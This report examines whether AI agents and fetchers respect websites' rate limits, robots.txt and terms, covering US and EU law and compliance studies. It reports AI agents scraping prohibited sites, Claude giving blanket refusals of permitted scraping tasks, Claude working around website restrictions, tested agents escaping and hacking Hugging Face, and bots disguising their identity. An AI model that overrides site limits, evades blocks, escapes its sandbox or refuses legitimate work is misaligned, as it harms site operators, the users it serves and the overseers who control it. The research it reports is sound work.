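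The agent takes instructions from its user, not from the archive. Anthropic wants Claude to treat instructions in web pages and other outside material as information, not as commands. The archive's note is still evidence that the server is near its limit, and Anthropic also wants Claude to consider the interests of people it doesn't work for. A quick reply to a second request wouldn't prove the archive wrong, since the server may be fast only because other agents are waiting.

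Waiting makes sense when the record is more than a century old. The user has to wait an hour, but she can spend most of it on something else. The agent should add a short random delay to the hour, in case thousands of other copies received the same reply and would all retry at once. If it has forty records to collect, it should check the archive's limits before it starts. Anthropic similarly says that a surgeon who has concerns about an operation should decline it beforehand instead of stopping halfway.

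The agent should ask the user how urgent the task is and what else would help, since she may need the record for a citizenship application that closes in 20 minutes, or she may be happy to have it next week. But it shouldn't treat her consent as settling whether to ignore the limit, because she can't give permission on behalf of the archive or its other visitors. If 5,000 agents each asked their user whether to ignore the limit for one page, most users would have the same good reason to say yes.

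Using another source may be better than waiting. A library might hold a copy of the scan, or the archive might offer its registers as one large download from a different server. Either would reduce the load on the busy server. The agent should tell the user where the copy came from, since a volunteer's transcription may contain errors that the original doesn't. It should also choose the source carefully, because if all 5,000 copies of the agent turned to the same small genealogy site, they would overload a server even less able to handle the traffic.

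Continuing is hard to justify for ordinary family research, but the citizenship deadline might justify it if no other source would do. An exception for real emergencies can work as a policy, because if one user in a thousand had an emergency, 5,000 copies would send only five extra requests. But an agent usually can't verify a deadline, and users who learn that urgent requests get an exception have a reason to claim urgency. Even in an emergency, the agent should send only one request, under its own name. Changing its address or posing as a browser would deceive the archive and make it harder for the staff to refuse the agent when the server really had no spare capacity.

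## Whose visit is it? Courts, laws and standards

When an AI agent opens a page for someone, the law could treat the visit as that person's own or as a separate act that needs the website's permission. Neither American nor European law has a single answer. In August 2026, a US appeals court decided that a shopper using an AI browser, rather than the company that made the browser, was visiting Amazon. The court was interpreting computer-crime statutes, so the same visit might still break a contract or count as trespass. Its reasoning also depended on how that browser worked.

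### What the robots.txt standard calls a crawler

OpenAI and Google say that robots.txt generally doesn't apply to fetches triggered by a user, and the wording of the standard partly supports them. RFC 9309 describes the file as a way for site owners to control access by "automatic clients known as crawlers". Its introduction contrasts crawlers with browsers, which display pages, and gives the example of a search engine that follows links to build an index. Koster's 1994 version defined robots as programs that retrieve many pages by following links. A fetcher that opens one page because a person asked about it fits neither description well.

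On the other hand, a program can be a crawler under RFC 9309 without collecting many pages, and a fetcher is automated. An agent that opens forty hotel pages from a list of search results also behaves much like a crawler, even if a person started the task. The standard has no rule for fetches that a person triggers, so OpenAI can exempt ChatGPT-User from robots.txt and Anthropic can apply it to Claude-User without either company contradicting the standard. The IETF could settle the definition in a revision, but following robots.txt would still be voluntary unless a law or contract required it.

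### Entering a computer without permission

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US anti-hacking law. It applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation or goes beyond the access they have. A violation can be a crime, and the victim can also sue if its losses reach $5,000 within a year. Those losses can include the cost of investigating an intrusion, so a site can sue over visits that put hardly any load on its server.

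*Tool or Intruder?* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, explains that courts have narrowed the law in recent years. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use for his work. The Supreme Court held that he hadn't exceeded his authorised access, despite his improper purpose, because that part of the database was open to him. He would have broken the law by entering files or folders that were closed to him.

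In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applied similar reasoning to public web pages. hiQ scraped LinkedIn profiles that anyone could read, and the court held that scraping such public data was not access "without authorization". LinkedIn eventually won because the trial court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by using fake profiles. hiQ accepted a judgment that included $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban.

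Pages behind a login are different because, on the reasoning of *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), both the user and the platform have to authorise the visit. People had let a company called Power use their Facebook accounts to gather their messages and contacts in one place. Power carried on after Facebook told it to stop, and the Ninth Circuit held it liable. The judges compared Power to someone who borrows the key to a friend's safe deposit box and arrives at the bank with a shotgun. The bank doesn't have to let that person in, even though the friend has given permission.

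### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in the store. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent name that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. In a cease-and-desist letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) complained that Comet hid its identity and put customers' data at risk. Amazon also said that Comet made shopping worse, for example by not offering to add products to an existing delivery.

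Amazon sued Perplexity in November. In its complaint, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Amazon sues Perplexity for alleged violations of Computer Fraud & Abuse Act* (2025), Amazon called Perplexity an intruder that used "code rather than a lockpick". Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a rival product that undermined its advertising. Neither side's argument depended on how much traffic Perplexity's assistant caused.

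On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction (a temporary order that applies while a case continues) that barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the Amazon data the agents had obtained. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that she relied on *Power Ventures* and found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had entered those systems without authorisation. Pattison and colleagues, writing before the appeal ruling, saw an emerging standard that would require permission from both the user and the platform.

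The order never took effect, because the Ninth Circuit paused it about a week later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). Stockopedia reported that at the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested one could see the user as "giving the key to Perplexity", which then entered Amazon's computers. He added that much of the case depended on finding the right analogy.

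On 4 August, the court rejected that way of seeing it and cancelled the injunction. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describes how the assistant works:

1. The user asks the assistant to find a product.
2. Comet, which runs on the user's computer, requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
3. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
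4. Perplexity's servers send back instructions, such as which link to open.
5. Comet opens the link, again from the user's computer.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's in this process. The judges concluded that Perplexity did not enter Amazon's computers by receiving screenshots and returning instructions. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and the judges took "whoever" to mean a person or company. The assistant is "a tool, not a person", so the user was the one who accessed Amazon. Amazon's claim under California's computer-crime law failed for the same reason, although that law defines access more broadly.

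The judges also noted that if using an assistant counted as unauthorised access, ordinary shoppers could face criminal charges. Courts generally interpret an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour, and the judges thought Amazon's reading went far beyond the statute's purpose of preventing hacking.

The decisive fact was which computer sent the requests. Calling the assistant a tool doesn't explain much by itself, because people are often responsible for what their tools do. If Perplexity ran the same browser in its own data centre, Amazon could receive identical requests and have a stronger case. Ropes & Gray therefore advise AI companies that sending requests from the user's device lowers their legal risk.

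In the Ninth Circuit, the main CFAA rulings now point to these results:

| Page | User's computer contacts the site | Operator's server contacts the site |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Probably no violation, under *hiQ* | Probably no violation, under *hiQ* |
| Behind a login | The user is the visitor, under *Amazon v. Perplexity* | Undecided for AI agents; *Power Ventures* favours a site that has told the operator to stop |

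User-triggered fetchers such as ChatGPT-User send requests from the operator's servers, so the Comet ruling doesn't protect them. *hiQ* probably protects them when they read only public pages. Courts haven't decided whether the user's permission is enough when an agent runs in the operator's data centre and logs in to the user's account after the site has told the operator to stop.

Commenting on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman expects courts to look closely at what else the software's maker does. He recalls a 2007 case in which the company RMG gave ticket brokers software for buying tickets quickly and relayed their requests through many IP addresses to avoid blocks. Ticketmaster won against RMG on several legal theories, even though the brokers ran the software. So a company that helps its users' agents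 get around blocks might lose the protection that Perplexity received.

### After the appeal

The judges wrote that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September.

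The case went back to the trial court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon says that server evidence contradicts something Perplexity told the judges. If Amazon proved that Perplexity's servers had contacted Amazon's directly, the August ruling would not cover those visits. The trial court still has to give a final judgment, because the appeal decided only whether Amazon was likely to win its computer-crime claims.

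Amazon had also begun blocking Meta's AI assistant, Muse, the day before. Amazon told Muse's users that unauthorised agents broke the conditions its customers had accepted. An Amazon spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. That comparison is reasonable for an app that runs its own ordering business, but weaker for a program that fills in an order from the customer's own browser.

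The contract argument works even if the visit counts as the user's. A shopper who has agreed not to send unauthorised agents breaks that promise by sending one, whichever computer makes the request. Amazon could then close the shopper's account without proving any harm to its servers. But few companies want to sue their own customers, so it matters more whether Amazon can hold the agent's maker responsible under contract law. A ruling on Amazon's new complaint could answer that question.

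Many sites have terms they could use in this way. *SCRAPEBENCH* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) examined 1,895 popular websites and found that 1,525 (80%) explicitly prohibited scraping in their terms of service. Only 602 (32%) did so in robots.txt, by excluding all crawlers or specific AI crawlers. An agent that checked only robots.txt would miss the prohibition at 1,024 of the sites.

But a term binds only people who have agreed to it, and agreement is easier to show for account holders than for visitors without accounts. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a California court allowed a company to scrape public pages while logged out.

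### A sign on the lawn

Another way to give robots.txt legal force would be to treat it as an access control under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids circumventing a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. The publisher Ziff Davis, which owns the news site Mashable, disallowed OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, in robots.txt. It accused OpenAI of ignoring the file and argued that this was circumvention.

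Sidney Stein, a federal judge in New York, dismissed this claim in December 2025. He wrote that robots.txt controls access no more than a "keep off the grass" sign controls access to a lawn, according to *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?* on Eric Goldman's blog. He also ruled that merely disregarding such instructions is not circumvention, according to Courthouse News.

Stein (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, refused to let Ziff Davis add allegations about industry practice, OpenAI's understanding of robots.txt and changes OpenAI had made to GPTBot. Even if OpenAI knew exactly what robots.txt meant, the file would still have been a request rather than a barrier.

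The decision is consistent with RFC 9309, but it doesn't bind other courts, and it left open whether OpenAI had infringed Ziff Davis's copyright by copying articles. A password, or a CDN that refuses connections from unapproved bots, would more plausibly count as an effective control, because a visitor can't get past it simply by ignoring it.

### Trespass by load

Server load does matter under the old doctrine of trespass to chattels, which protects movable property, such as a car or a computer, from interference. Unlike a claim about permission alone, the doctrine requires the owner to show harm, or at least a threat of harm.

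In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal court in California applied the doctrine to a crawler. Bidder's Edge ran a website for comparing auctions on several sites, and its crawler made up about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic. eBay could handle that amount. But the judge reasoned that if he allowed this crawler, other companies would send their own, and together they could slow the site down or make it unavailable. He ordered Bidder's Edge to stop crawling eBay.

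Twenty crawlers of that size would add 30% to eBay's traffic, so the judge was in effect enforcing a limit on crawlers' combined traffic. The problem with his reasoning is that almost any visit becomes harmful if you imagine enough other visitors doing the same.

The California Supreme Court was stricter in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Hamidi, a former employee, had sent emails criticising Intel to tens of thousands of its staff. Intel had told him to stop, and the emails took up employees' time, but they neither damaged its computers nor kept them from working properly. The court held that this was not trespass to chattels. Owners whose systems face a real threat of overload may still have a claim, but an owner can't win just by showing that it didn't want the messages.

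If the hotel guide sued over the 3,000 agents that opened 60,000 pages in ten seconds, the outcome would probably depend on who made the visits. If each visit was the user's own, each defendant sent 20 requests, too few to impair the server, and the guide would probably lose against any of them under *Hamidi*. If TripBot's developer made all the visits, a court would add the requests together. The developer would then have sent sixty times as many requests as the server could answer, and the claim would be strong.

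The Ninth Circuit didn't answer this in Amazon's case because it expressly left tort claims, including trespass, for another time. A court could decide that the user is the one who enters the site under the CFAA and still hold the developer responsible for software that sends 3,000 users' agents there at full speed. Such a ruling would matter more to overloaded sites than the one about Comet. It would help little if the 3,000 agents came from hundreds of developers, since the guide would again need the argument from *eBay* about what happens when others do the same.

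Pattison and colleagues think that reports of heavy AI traffic could strengthen trespass claims, but such lawsuits are rare because the site has to prove the harm. The Wikimedia Foundation has measured the total load from bots, but it would still be hard to prove how much harm a particular operator caused, because many of the bots hide who runs them.

### The European opt-out

In the European Union, the best-developed rules concern copying. The 2019 copyright directive allows text and data mining, the automated analysis of text and data to produce information. Article 4 lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for this purpose, unless the rights holder has expressly reserved the right. For material published online, the reservation should be machine-readable.

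Article 3 has a separate rule for research organisations and cultural heritage institutions that mine for scientific research. Rights holders can't opt out of it, but they may take the measures needed, and no more, to protect the security and integrity of their servers. This limit resembles Pattison and colleagues' necessity test. The directive's preamble mentions the many requests and downloads that mining can cause. A publisher can therefore slow down a university's crawler to protect its own server, but can't forbid the mining merely because it objects.

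The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for recognising and respecting Article 4 reservations. A code of practice from July 2025 gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. A robots.txt file is only a request on its own, but companies that sign the code's copyright chapter commit to the regulator that their crawlers will read and follow it as RFC 9309 defines it. They also commit to respecting other suitable machine-readable opt-outs.

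The code doesn't list every format that counts as suitable. From December 2025 into January 2026, the European Commission consulted on which opt-out formats were technically workable and widely used, aiming to publish a list of generally agreed ones. If that list included a format such as `Content-Usage`, companies that signed the code would find it hard to justify ignoring that format.

None of this clearly decides whose visit an agent makes. The code's commitment on robots.txt covers crawlers that collect data for mining and for training models, and a fetcher that opens one page to answer a question may do neither. In 2014, the EU's Court of Justice held that the temporary copies a person's browser makes while displaying a page don't need the rights holder's permission. That reasoning could extend to a browsing agent on the user's computer, but it is harder to apply to an AI company that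 keeps a copy on its server and reuses it for other people. A court would have to decide whether composing an answer from a fetched page counts as text and data mining, and if so, who is doing it.

### A right to send an agent

The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026), a US Senate bill, would let people on the largest platforms appoint an AI agent to shop, manage their accounts and post for them "on the same terms as a user". Senator Mark Warner released the text as a discussion draft on 29 June and introduced the bill on 21 July as S. 5051. In July it was before the Senate's commerce committee, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

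The draft covers platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in a month, so the hotel guide could still refuse agents. Companies that offer agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Their agents would owe users duties of care and loyalty that terms of service couldn't remove. Platforms could refuse an agent if its provider hadn't registered, the agent repeatedly enabled fraud or the user had withdrawn consent.

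Platforms could also set security standards and turn away agents that failed them, but would have to report each refusal to the FTC and give the provider time to fix the problem. In support of his AI bills, Warner cited an incident that OpenAI reported on the day he introduced this bill, in which agents the company was testing escaped and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

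Warner treats the load agents put on a platform separately from their permission to use it. A platform could set reasonable thresholds for the number and frequency of an agent's requests and charge a fee above them. For example, a shop might allow each agent 500 requests a day and charge for more. The fee would have to be reasonably proportional to the cost, complexity and risk of serving the agent, and the agent's provider could ask the FTC to review it. The platform could also limit a provider whose agents together exceeded the platform's published expectations. These rules would let a platform protect its servers but make it hard to keep out competitors with an inflated fee.

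The draft bill requires platforms to build special interfaces for agents, but Davis Wright Tremaine points out that it doesn't address agents that control the user's own browser, as Comet does. If the bill became law in this form, Amazon would have to admit registered agents through a separate interface, and the courts would still have to decide whether Amazon could block Comet from its ordinary website.

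## Do automated visitors keep limits that are not enforced?

Some automated visitors keep limits that are not enforced. In tests from 2024 and 2025, most large companies' crawlers stayed out of websites that disallowed them in robots.txt. Fetchers that retrieve pages to answer a user's question often didn't read the file, and AI agents told to scrape a page nearly always scraped it, even on sites that prohibit scraping. These results are easy to misread, because a client can keep a rule by accident or refuse a task without understanding the rule.

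### Keeping a rule by accident

The simplest way to measure compliance is to compare a site's robots.txt with its server log. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) did this in *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives*. They tested a series of robots.txt files at their own institution and used 40 days of web logs to track 130 named bots and many anonymous ones.

The bots complied less as the rules became stricter. A likely reason is that operators lose more by obeying strict rules, since a delay between requests only makes a crawl take longer, while a complete ban ends it. A site owner who bans crawlers from the whole site can therefore expect less compliance than one who asks them to slow down.

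Kim and colleagues also found that AI search crawlers rarely checked robots.txt. Such crawlers can still score highly on compliance. Suppose the hotel guide's robots.txt sets a delay of ten seconds between requests, and a search crawler visits twice an hour. The crawler complies without reading the file. If the file disallows only the guide's search results and the crawler collects only articles, it complies with that rule by accident too.

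A crawler like this causes the guide no trouble for now, but if its operator decided to fetch two pages a second, the line in robots.txt wouldn't slow it down. To tell whether a crawler is following the rule or just happens to stay within it, researchers have to change the rule and see whether the crawler's behaviour changes. Varying the file, as Kim's group did, makes this possible, which is its main advantage over counting violations in old logs.

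Logs also depend on the names that clients declare. A scraper posing as GPTBot can make OpenAI's crawler look worse than it is, and Chen and colleagues point out that a study based on declared names would miss xAI's fetcher, which imitates a browser. One institution's website may also attract different bots from those that visit a newspaper's or a shop's.

### Sites that told crawlers to stay out

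Researchers can remove some of this ambiguity by setting up a site, banning every crawler and seeing which ones crawl it anyway. For *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) set up two small sites, one that disallowed all crawlers with a single rule and one that listed AI crawlers by name.

Nine AI crawlers visited on their own between September 2024 and March 2025. Seven obeyed robots.txt, including GPTBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot and Common Crawl's CCBot. Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner ByteDance, fetched the file and then disobeyed it. ChatGPT-User visited once and did not fetch the file. The researchers couldn't explain this visit, because ChatGPT-User is supposed to visit only when a user asks.

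This is a better record than many artists expected. Liu and colleagues also surveyed 203 artists, and 77% of those who had never heard of robots.txt doubted that AI companies would respect it. One asked why "a polite notice on a website" would stop companies that copyright didn't stop. But the test sites contained only basic text and images, so operators lost little by keeping their crawlers out. They might be less willing to skip a large news archive.

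The results for AI assistants were more mixed. In November 2024, Liu's group asked assistants to open pages on the two sites. The fetchers built into ChatGPT and Meta's assistant read robots.txt and obeyed it. But many apps in ChatGPT's store fetched pages through crawlers run by other companies. Of 23 such crawlers, 20 never requested robots.txt and another usually didn't. One had a bug that kept it from fetching the file correctly, which suggests that its developer meant it to check. Only one read the file and obeyed it.

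A site owner who had read OpenAI's documentation at the time could therefore have disallowed ChatGPT-User and still received visits from ChatGPT's users through these apps. To disallow those visits too, the owner would have needed to know the name of each app's crawler, and most of the crawlers would have ignored the rule anyway.

Cui, Zha and colleagues (2025), in *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, studied 18 bots connected with language models and collected 582,281 robots.txt files. OpenAI's fetcher, ChatGPT-User, fetched pages on the researchers' own server that the server's robots.txt disallowed.

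They also tested whether language models had memorised text from sites that disallow the models' crawlers. Commercial models reproduced 382 of 2,622 test sentences. This is weaker evidence that crawlers ignored the rules, because a company can get a page's text without sending its own crawler there. Another site may have copied the page, or the company may have collected it before the owner added the ban. Cui and colleagues found 5,880 cases in which a site's rules for an AI company's bot conflicted with its rules for CCBot, whose collections many AI developers use. An owner who bans OpenAI's GPTBot but admits CCBot may still be supplying OpenAI with the text.

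### One fetcher, several answers

The tests of ChatGPT-User show how quickly a compliance figure can become outdated:

| Date | Who tested it | What ChatGPT-User did |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Liu and colleagues | Read robots.txt and stayed out |
| September 2024 to March 2025 | Liu and colleagues | Visited once, unprompted, without reading the file |
| Published in 2025 | Cui and colleagues | Fetched disallowed pages |
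| Published in August 2025 | Cloudflare | Read the file and stopped |
| September to November 2026 | Chen and colleagues | Never requested the file |

On 9 December 2025, OpenAI removed its promise that ChatGPT-User would follow robots.txt, according to PPC Land. That probably explains why the fetcher stopped crawling Cloudflare's test sites in 2025 but didn't look for the file a year later. The change can't explain why Liu's and Cui's groups disagree, because both published before it. OpenAI's software may have behaved differently from week to week, or depending on how a user phrased the question.

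A site owner who relied on the favourable results from 2024 would thus have been misinformed by the end of 2026, even though the site had not changed. The same could happen with Anthropic's fetcher, because its good record also depends on a policy the company can revise.

### Asking a fetcher to wait ten seconds

Chen and colleagues ran the most recent of these tests, on the live fetchers of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Only Anthropic's fetcher, Claude-User, requested robots.txt. It fetched the file within a second before its first page request, and 99.9% of its page requests came within an hour of a robots.txt request.

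The result for xAI is less certain than the one for OpenAI. Chen's group identified each company's page requests by a tag in the URL, but a fetcher's request for robots.txt doesn't include the tag. xAI's fetcher looks like a browser, so any request it made for robots.txt would have been hard to tell apart from anyone else's. A site owner couldn't easily identify the fetcher by IP address either, because only 38 of a random sample of 100 of its page requests came from hosting companies' networks.

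Chen and colleagues summarise these results by saying that OpenAI and xAI "do not honor robots.txt". However, their test sites allowed every crawler to fetch every page, so the study shows which fetchers read the file but not whether they would obey a ban. We can reasonably infer that a fetcher that never reads the file won't follow a ban in it, except by accident. The results are consistent with Anthropic's promise that Claude-User would stay out if the file disallowed it, but they don't confirm that promise.

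The study also tested whether the fetchers would slow down when asked. The server refused some requests with a 503 or 429 status and a Retry-After header of ten seconds. None of the fetchers waited ten seconds and then tried again. OpenAI's retried before the ten seconds were up after the 503 and did not retry after the 429. Anthropic's did not retry after either. xAI's sent its usual batch of overlapping requests, so the researchers could not tell whether any was a retry.

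Chen and colleagues count all three companies as ignoring Retry-After, which is a little unfair to Anthropic. The header sets a ten-second wait before a client may return, and a client that never returns has kept that limit. But the user then gets no answer from a page that might have been available a moment later. Anthropic's service kept reporting a page as broken for up to about 11 hours after the researchers had repaired it.

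The fetchers also differed in how many requests they sent for one question when something went wrong:

| What the server did | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported an internal error (500) | 3 to 8 | 1 | 5 to 7, overlapping |
| Refused the page (403) or couldn't find it (404) | 1 | 1 | 4 to 14, overlapping |
| Redirected the fetcher endlessly | Followed 1 redirect | Followed 9 | Followed 57 to 77 |

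Suppose 1,000 people each ask about a different page on the hotel guide while its server is returning internal errors. If they all use OpenAI's service, the guide would receive between 3,000 and 8,000 requests instead of the usual 1,000 or so. The extra traffic would arrive when the server is least able to handle it. Anthropic's fetcher would send about 1,000 requests. xAI's would send 5,000 to 7,000, roughly as many as it sends when the server is working normally.

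OpenAI's fetcher retried after an internal error, which may be temporary, but stopped after a 403 or 404, where trying again is pointless. Its developers evidently programmed it to react to status codes, so it seems more likely that they overlooked the wait or chose to leave it out than that the fetcher couldn't read the reply.

These numbers come from small tests, with at least three runs for most conditions, on two new websites that the researchers owned. They confirmed that the Retry-After header reached an ordinary test program outside their network, but they couldn't see what each company's fetcher received. The companies may also treat established sites differently. The contrast between one request and several is clear enough to hold despite these uncertainties, but the exact ranges might not.

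### Agents told to scrape a page

Fetchers follow the policy their developers wrote into the software, but an AI agent may have to decide for itself whether a rule applies. Imperial and colleagues tested such decisions with ScrapeBench, which gives a model a simple page-fetching tool and tells it to scrape a particular website's landing page.

The collection contained 1,626 popular sites that prohibited scraping in their terms of service, in robots.txt or in both. An agent counted as complying on these sites if it fetched nothing other than the terms and robots.txt. Another 269 sites had no such prohibition, and an agent that declined the task on one of them counted as over-refusing.

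The researchers tried eight prompts on six models. The neutral prompt contained only the task. Others mentioned that sites have rules, told the agent to follow them, linked to them or included their full text. The strongest added that breaking the rules might violate a contract or the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. One prompt told the agent to ignore the rules. The table gives the share of prohibited sites that each agent left alone under four of the prompts:

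| Agent | Task only | Links to the rules | Full text and legal warning | Told to ignore the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Near 0 | 41.5% | 85.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Near 0 | 16.6% | 85.7% | 41.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | Near 0 | 14.2% | 60.6% | 11.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 11% | 7.9% | 59.7% | 0.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Near 0 | 4.7% | 62.7% | 9.5% |
| Qwen3 Max | Near 0 | 7.6% | 13.8% | 1.7% |

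A general reminder that most websites have policies on scraping made little difference, since no agent complied on more than 6% of the sites. A direct instruction to comply raised compliance to 40.1% for Claude and 26.8% for Gemini. Pasting in the full text of the policy, even without an instruction to obey it, raised compliance above 70% for Claude, Gemini and GPT, but Qwen stayed at 2.9%.

Few people who want a page scraped will first copy the site's terms into the prompt. Imperial and colleagues therefore expect compliance in everyday use to be closer to the results for the neutral prompt. They suggest that AI companies could add the rules, and an instruction to follow them, to their models' standing instructions. This might work for many sites, although long legal texts would make each visit slower and more expensive.

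Who supplies the text would also matter, because most agents stopped checking the originals when the rules were already in the prompt. Claude looked up robots.txt on every site when the prompt contained only links, but on 1.6% of sites when the prompt also included the text and the legal warning. If a user pasted in false or outdated terms, most of the agents would probably not notice.

### What counted as a prohibition

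Agents often looked at the rules and scraped anyway. When GPT had links to the rules, it fetched robots.txt for every site and the terms for 82.8% of them, but it left only 14.2% of the prohibited sites alone.

The reasons agents give help explain their violations. Imperial and colleagues sampled 1,260 violations and found a stated reason in 535. In 69.7% of these, the agent had concluded that robots.txt allowed scraping and had disregarded the terms. In another 18.5%, it had misread the terms as permission. The agent dismissed the terms as not legally binding in only 0.9%. These reasons may not be what caused the behaviour, and the agents gave none in more than half the sample.

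Because 1,024 of the sites prohibited scraping only in their terms, an agent that followed robots.txt perfectly but never opened the terms would avoid only 37% of the prohibited sites. Claude did slightly better than that when it had links to the rules. The other five agents did much worse, so disregarding the terms can't fully explain their results.

Part of the rest may come from how the researchers labelled the sites. They counted a robots.txt file as a prohibition even if it excluded only a particular AI crawler, such as ClaudeBot, but the test agents identified themselves as "AcademicResearchBot". Liu and colleagues found that fewer than 2% of the popular sites they studied disallowed all crawlers, so most of the files in ScrapeBench probably named particular crawlers. An agent could fetch those sites' landing pages without breaking the rules as written, though it would still be overlooking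 a strong hint that the owner doesn't want AI companies to take the text.

The labels for terms of service are broad too. Imperial and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort the terms and told it to treat a ban on copying or reproducing content as a ban on scraping, even if the terms never mentioned scraping. The sites labelled as prohibiting scraping include the English Wiktionary, whose text anyone may reuse. The researchers checked 15% of the sites by hand and agreed with almost all the labels, but they applied the same broad criteria. Some of the agents' supposed misreadings may therefore be reasonable disagreements with the labels.

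A narrower definition would hardly improve the results for the neutral prompt. Five of the six agents scraped nearly every site, so they must have scraped most of the sites with plain bans.

ScrapeBench also provides little evidence about traffic. Each task involved one landing page, with a two-second pause between tasks, and a single extra visit is harmless to any popular site. The agents went against the owners' wishes about access and use, which might not bother someone who cares mainly about keeping servers running. Newer models have also appeared since the test, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3, which Chen's group used. These newer models may behave better or worse, so the percentages describe only the six models tested.

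### Refusing without distinguishing

Claude's best score came from the prompt that told it to ignore the rules. It didn't scrape 99.7% of the prohibited sites, but it also refused on 98.5% of the sites that didn't prohibit scraping (about 265 of 269). Imperial and colleagues read the responses and found blanket refusals with no reasoning about the particular site. They suggest that the instruction to ignore the terms triggered Claude's safety training.

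Such a refusal can make sense as a reaction to a user who seems to want something improper. But it doesn't show that Claude understood the sites' rules. For that, it helps to compare how often an agent declined on prohibited sites with how often it declined on permitted ones:

| Who declined | Prompt | Prohibited sites | Permitted sites | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Full text of the rules | 83.6% | 8.2% | 75.4 |
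| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full text of the rules | 75.2% | 1.5% | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Told to ignore the rules | 99.7% | 98.5% | 1.2 |
| People | Task only | 48.9% | 38.9% | 10.0 |
| People | Full text and legal warning | 65.1% | 45.8% | 19.3 |

Claude and Gemini told the two kinds of site apart fairly well when they were shown the rules. When Claude had to ignore the rules, it hardly distinguished between the sites, even though its compliance score was higher.

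The people in the table were 180 paid participants who each decided whether to scrape 15 websites. On the neutral prompt, they declined on 48.9% of the prohibited sites, while most of the agents declined on almost none, although the paper's abstract describes the two groups' compliance as comparable. The participants were also much more likely than most agents to decline when scraping was allowed. They seem to have been wary of scraping in general, and reading the rules changed their decisions only moderately. Those who opened a prohibited site's terms declined 67.1% of the time, compared with 55.7% for those who didn't, but people who open the terms may be more careful to begin with.

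The comparison isn't quite fair to the agents, because they received an order. The participants were choosing whether to press a button, so declining was an obvious option, and they received nine dollars either way. An employee whose boss said "scrape this page" might also have obeyed more often than the participants did.

### Reading, understanding and keeping a limit

Claude scraped nearly every prohibited site in ScrapeBench when the prompt contained only the task, but Anthropic's fetcher, Claude-User, checked robots.txt before almost every page in Chen and colleagues' tests. The software around the model probably explains the difference. Claude-User seems to fetch the file automatically and store its rules between visits. ScrapeBench's tool didn't do this, so any check was left to the model.

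A developer can therefore make an agent read robots.txt without improving the model. The agent's software could also block a disallowed page, even if the model requested it. This works because robots.txt has a fixed location and format, so a program can apply its rules without interpreting anyone's intentions.

An agent has to find and interpret a website's terms of service, and two of Claude's attempts show how this can go wrong. For Microsoft's website, the prompt's link to the terms led to a page about recycling instead. Claude noticed the mistake, saw that robots.txt allowed the landing page and scraped it. For the car rental company Budget, the terms appeared only with JavaScript, which Claude's tool couldn't run. Claude said it couldn't confirm that scraping was allowed and declined. According to the researchers' labels, Claude guessed wrong both times, since Microsoft prohibited scraping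 and Budget didn't.

An agent that understands a limit may still break it to finish its task. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. In ScrapeBench, GPT-5.2 read 409 of the sites through outside services that fetch pages for other programs, but few of those sites had blocked it first, so it was seldom getting around a refusal.

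Limits on traffic should be the easiest to keep because they require so little judgement. Any program can read a ten-second wait set by a server, while a word like "reproduce" may need legal interpretation. OpenAI's fetcher still returned early. Ordinary web software has long been able to read a Retry-After header and wait, so OpenAI could correct this without training a new model.

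## Do quotas and prices reach the combined load?

Quotas and prices usually apply to each client separately, so a server can still receive too many requests even when every client stays within its quota and pays. A cap on the whole service protects the server, but the owner then has to decide whose requests to refuse. Prices can reduce the number of fetches, though a flat price per page has little to do with the load each page causes.

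### Five hundred agents within their quota

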